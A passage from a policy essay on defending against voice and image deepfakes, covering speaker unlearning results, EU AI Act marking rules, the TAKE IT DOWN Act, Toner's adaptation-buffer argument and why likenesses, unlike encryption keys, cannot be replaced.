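Recordings of two different people also score about 0.169. Listeners' similarity ratings for the protected speakers fell from 4.44 to 1.28. The method also reduced the score for a speaker who was not in the training data, from 0.678 to 0.186.

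Leaving the ten people's recordings out of training made almost no difference to how well the model could clone their voices, because it had learned to copy voices in general. Leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data did make a substantial difference. Excluding data can keep a model from learning about a distinctive subject, but a person who opts out of a voice model's training data gains very little protection against having their voice cloned.

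Unlearning has practical limits too. Kim and colleagues trained on about 15 minutes of speech from each protected person, far more than an attacker needs. They found little difference between removing one speaker and removing ten, but a public service might receive millions of removal requests. An attacker could also use a different model, or retrain this one if its parameters were public.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person may prevent others with similar voices from using the system. This problem grows with the number of people protected. Suppose a service compares each new sample with a list of forbidden voices, and any two strangers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, the highest rate NIST allows for biometric logins. With 100 names on the list, about 1% of ordinary users would wrongly match someone on it. With 10,000 names, about 63% would, if the comparisons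 were independent. Such a list may therefore work for a small group, such as presidents and film stars, but not for everyone who wants protection.

### Marks, removal duties and bans

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

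Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) describes the voluntary code of practice for companies to show compliance. For sound, pictures and video shared online, the code calls for two marks: digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark in the content. Companies must also offer a tool that detects the marks. They may retire the tool only if its replacement is at least as good and still recognises older marks. This is a sensible rule for retiring any safeguard.

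The code does not require a watermark in text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because current methods cannot mark text that short. This exempts a two-line request to pay an invoice, which is also the forgery that needs the least source material.

Organisations that publish deepfakes must also label them, but this duty does not cover personal, non-professional use, and a fraudster would ignore it. Marks are more useful for confirming where suspicious content came from than for showing that it is real. A mark shows that a recording is artificial, but an unmarked recording may still come from an AI tool that adds no mark.

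Two newer laws deal with sexual images. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent (Free Speech Coalition, *TAKE IT DOWN Act Provisions Coming into Effect May 19*). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). Platforms that don't comply face a penalty of $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

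The removal duty works best against a single image that many people repost. When someone can make new fakes from the same photograph in seconds, the fakes are not identical copies, and the victim may have to report each one separately.

The EU has gone further by restricting the tools. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems made to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The official text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also bans general systems if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

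These laws apply no matter how many photographs were used to make a fake, so they do not weaken as models need fewer. The EU's test can also become stricter without an amendment, because what counts as an adequate safeguard changes with the technology. A rule that exempted systems needing more than 20 photographs would have been out of date within a couple of years.

### The adaptation buffer

A new capability usually reaches a few developers before it reaches everyone. Toner's 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an adaptation buffer and argues that society should use it to prepare. She is responding to proposals to indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous AI capabilities by tracking advanced chips and locking down models.

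Toner argues that a government can watch the companies building the best models because the cost of building one keeps rising and few companies can afford it. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, and a criminal needs only a fixed level. A government trying to keep that level from everyone would have to monitor more and more people, with less and less success.

She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch the large stocks, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil, which contains traces of uranium. The material an attacker needed to imitate a voice or face shrank in a similar way, from a broadcaster's archive to one social media post.

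The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls have been partly enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, the controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Few organisations can produce new laboratory data on dangerous viruses, so these data are more like enriched uranium than photographs are. Toner's objection is therefore weaker for biology data, at least until models need much less of it.

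Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a dangerous capability, and that researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. The buffer begins when people can clearly see the capability coming, so it includes any warning before the first demonstration as well as the diffusion lag afterwards.

Forecasting is more useful to organisations that change slowly. The typical lag for language models is only 4 to 10 months, so a bank that needs three years to replace a safeguard would have to start at least two years and two months before the first demonstration. If the developer publishes the model's parameters immediately, as several voice developers have, the bank would have to start three years before.

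Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had made a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. They argued that controlling the spread gets harder as more developers become able to build advanced systems, and that it blocks good uses as well as bad ones.

People who favour stricter controls can reply that preparation may fail, and that one successful biological attack could kill millions. Toner accepts that danger and says her strategy might not be enough. The buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. A new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models more dangerous. Some defences, such as those of power and water companies, may also take too long to rebuild.

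For biology, one reader who replied to Toner suggested concentrating safeguards on the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. Toner's examples include screening by companies that make DNA to order. This screening does not depend on data being scarce, so it could still stop some attackers after a model has learned what its developers tried to withhold.

### Where the comparison with cryptography breaks down

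People can replace an encryption key but not a face. Nobody can issue a child with a new face that earlier photographs don't show.

This matters less for logins, because a bank can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, so old recordings no longer give access to the account. It matters much more when the harm comes from the likeness itself, as with a fake sexual image, because the victim has no system to upgrade. Cryptography has the same problem with messages that attackers have already recorded. For likenesses, a schedule can set dates for tools, platforms and laws, but it cannot restore the protection that the victim has lost.

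Cryptographers also have an agreed unit for measuring attacks, the number of operations, but there is no such unit for how persuasive a cloned voice is. Similarity scores differ between verification networks, and a listener's judgement depends on the story as well as the voice. One victim in New Hampshire told a newspaper that a caller had presented the story convincingly "with my son's voice full of terror". Scams in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble are older than voice cloning, so even a poor clone may fool a frightened listener.

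The most serious weakness in the proposed labels is that a company wanting to keep a safeguard can always say the test used the wrong network, the wrong listeners or an unrealistic call. Public estimates in dollars and operations helped defeat the proposed extension for SHA-1 certificates, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how convincing a voice is.

A regulator can partly avoid the problem by having an event trigger the safeguard. For example, it could disallow a voice login if independent testers get into more than 1% of volunteers' accounts using a public tool and 30 seconds of each person's speech. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone could see whether the testers had succeeded. This works for software, which a tester can attack repeatedly, but less well for people, because a realistic test would have to frighten volunteers with a call they did not know was fake.

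A forecast can be wrong even when it uses an agreed unit. Walker's forecast about SHA-1 contained errors, but the agreed unit let readers find them quickly.

Retiring a safeguard or restricting a tool early also has drawbacks, including some for disabled people. A customer who cannot see a screen or use a keypad may find voice login much easier than an app. Voice cloning can give people who have lost their speech a synthetic voice that resembles their own. They may have only a few short recordings from before they lost it, so a minimum sample length would exclude some of the people who benefit most from cloning with little data.

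According to Orrick, the European Commission's guidelines already exempt customised synthetic voices that help people communicate from the marking duty, as long as the voices do not alter the meaning. For someone cloning their own voice, a consent check is less of a burden than a minimum recording length, provided the company accepts other proof from people who can no longer read a sentence aloud.

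A bank could keep voice login for customers who need it but also require a registered phone or security key. The bank would have to check that those customers can use the second device. A regulator could make this testing a condition of the end date. That would delay some retirements, but it would give banks a reason to start the work while the old safeguard is only deprecated.
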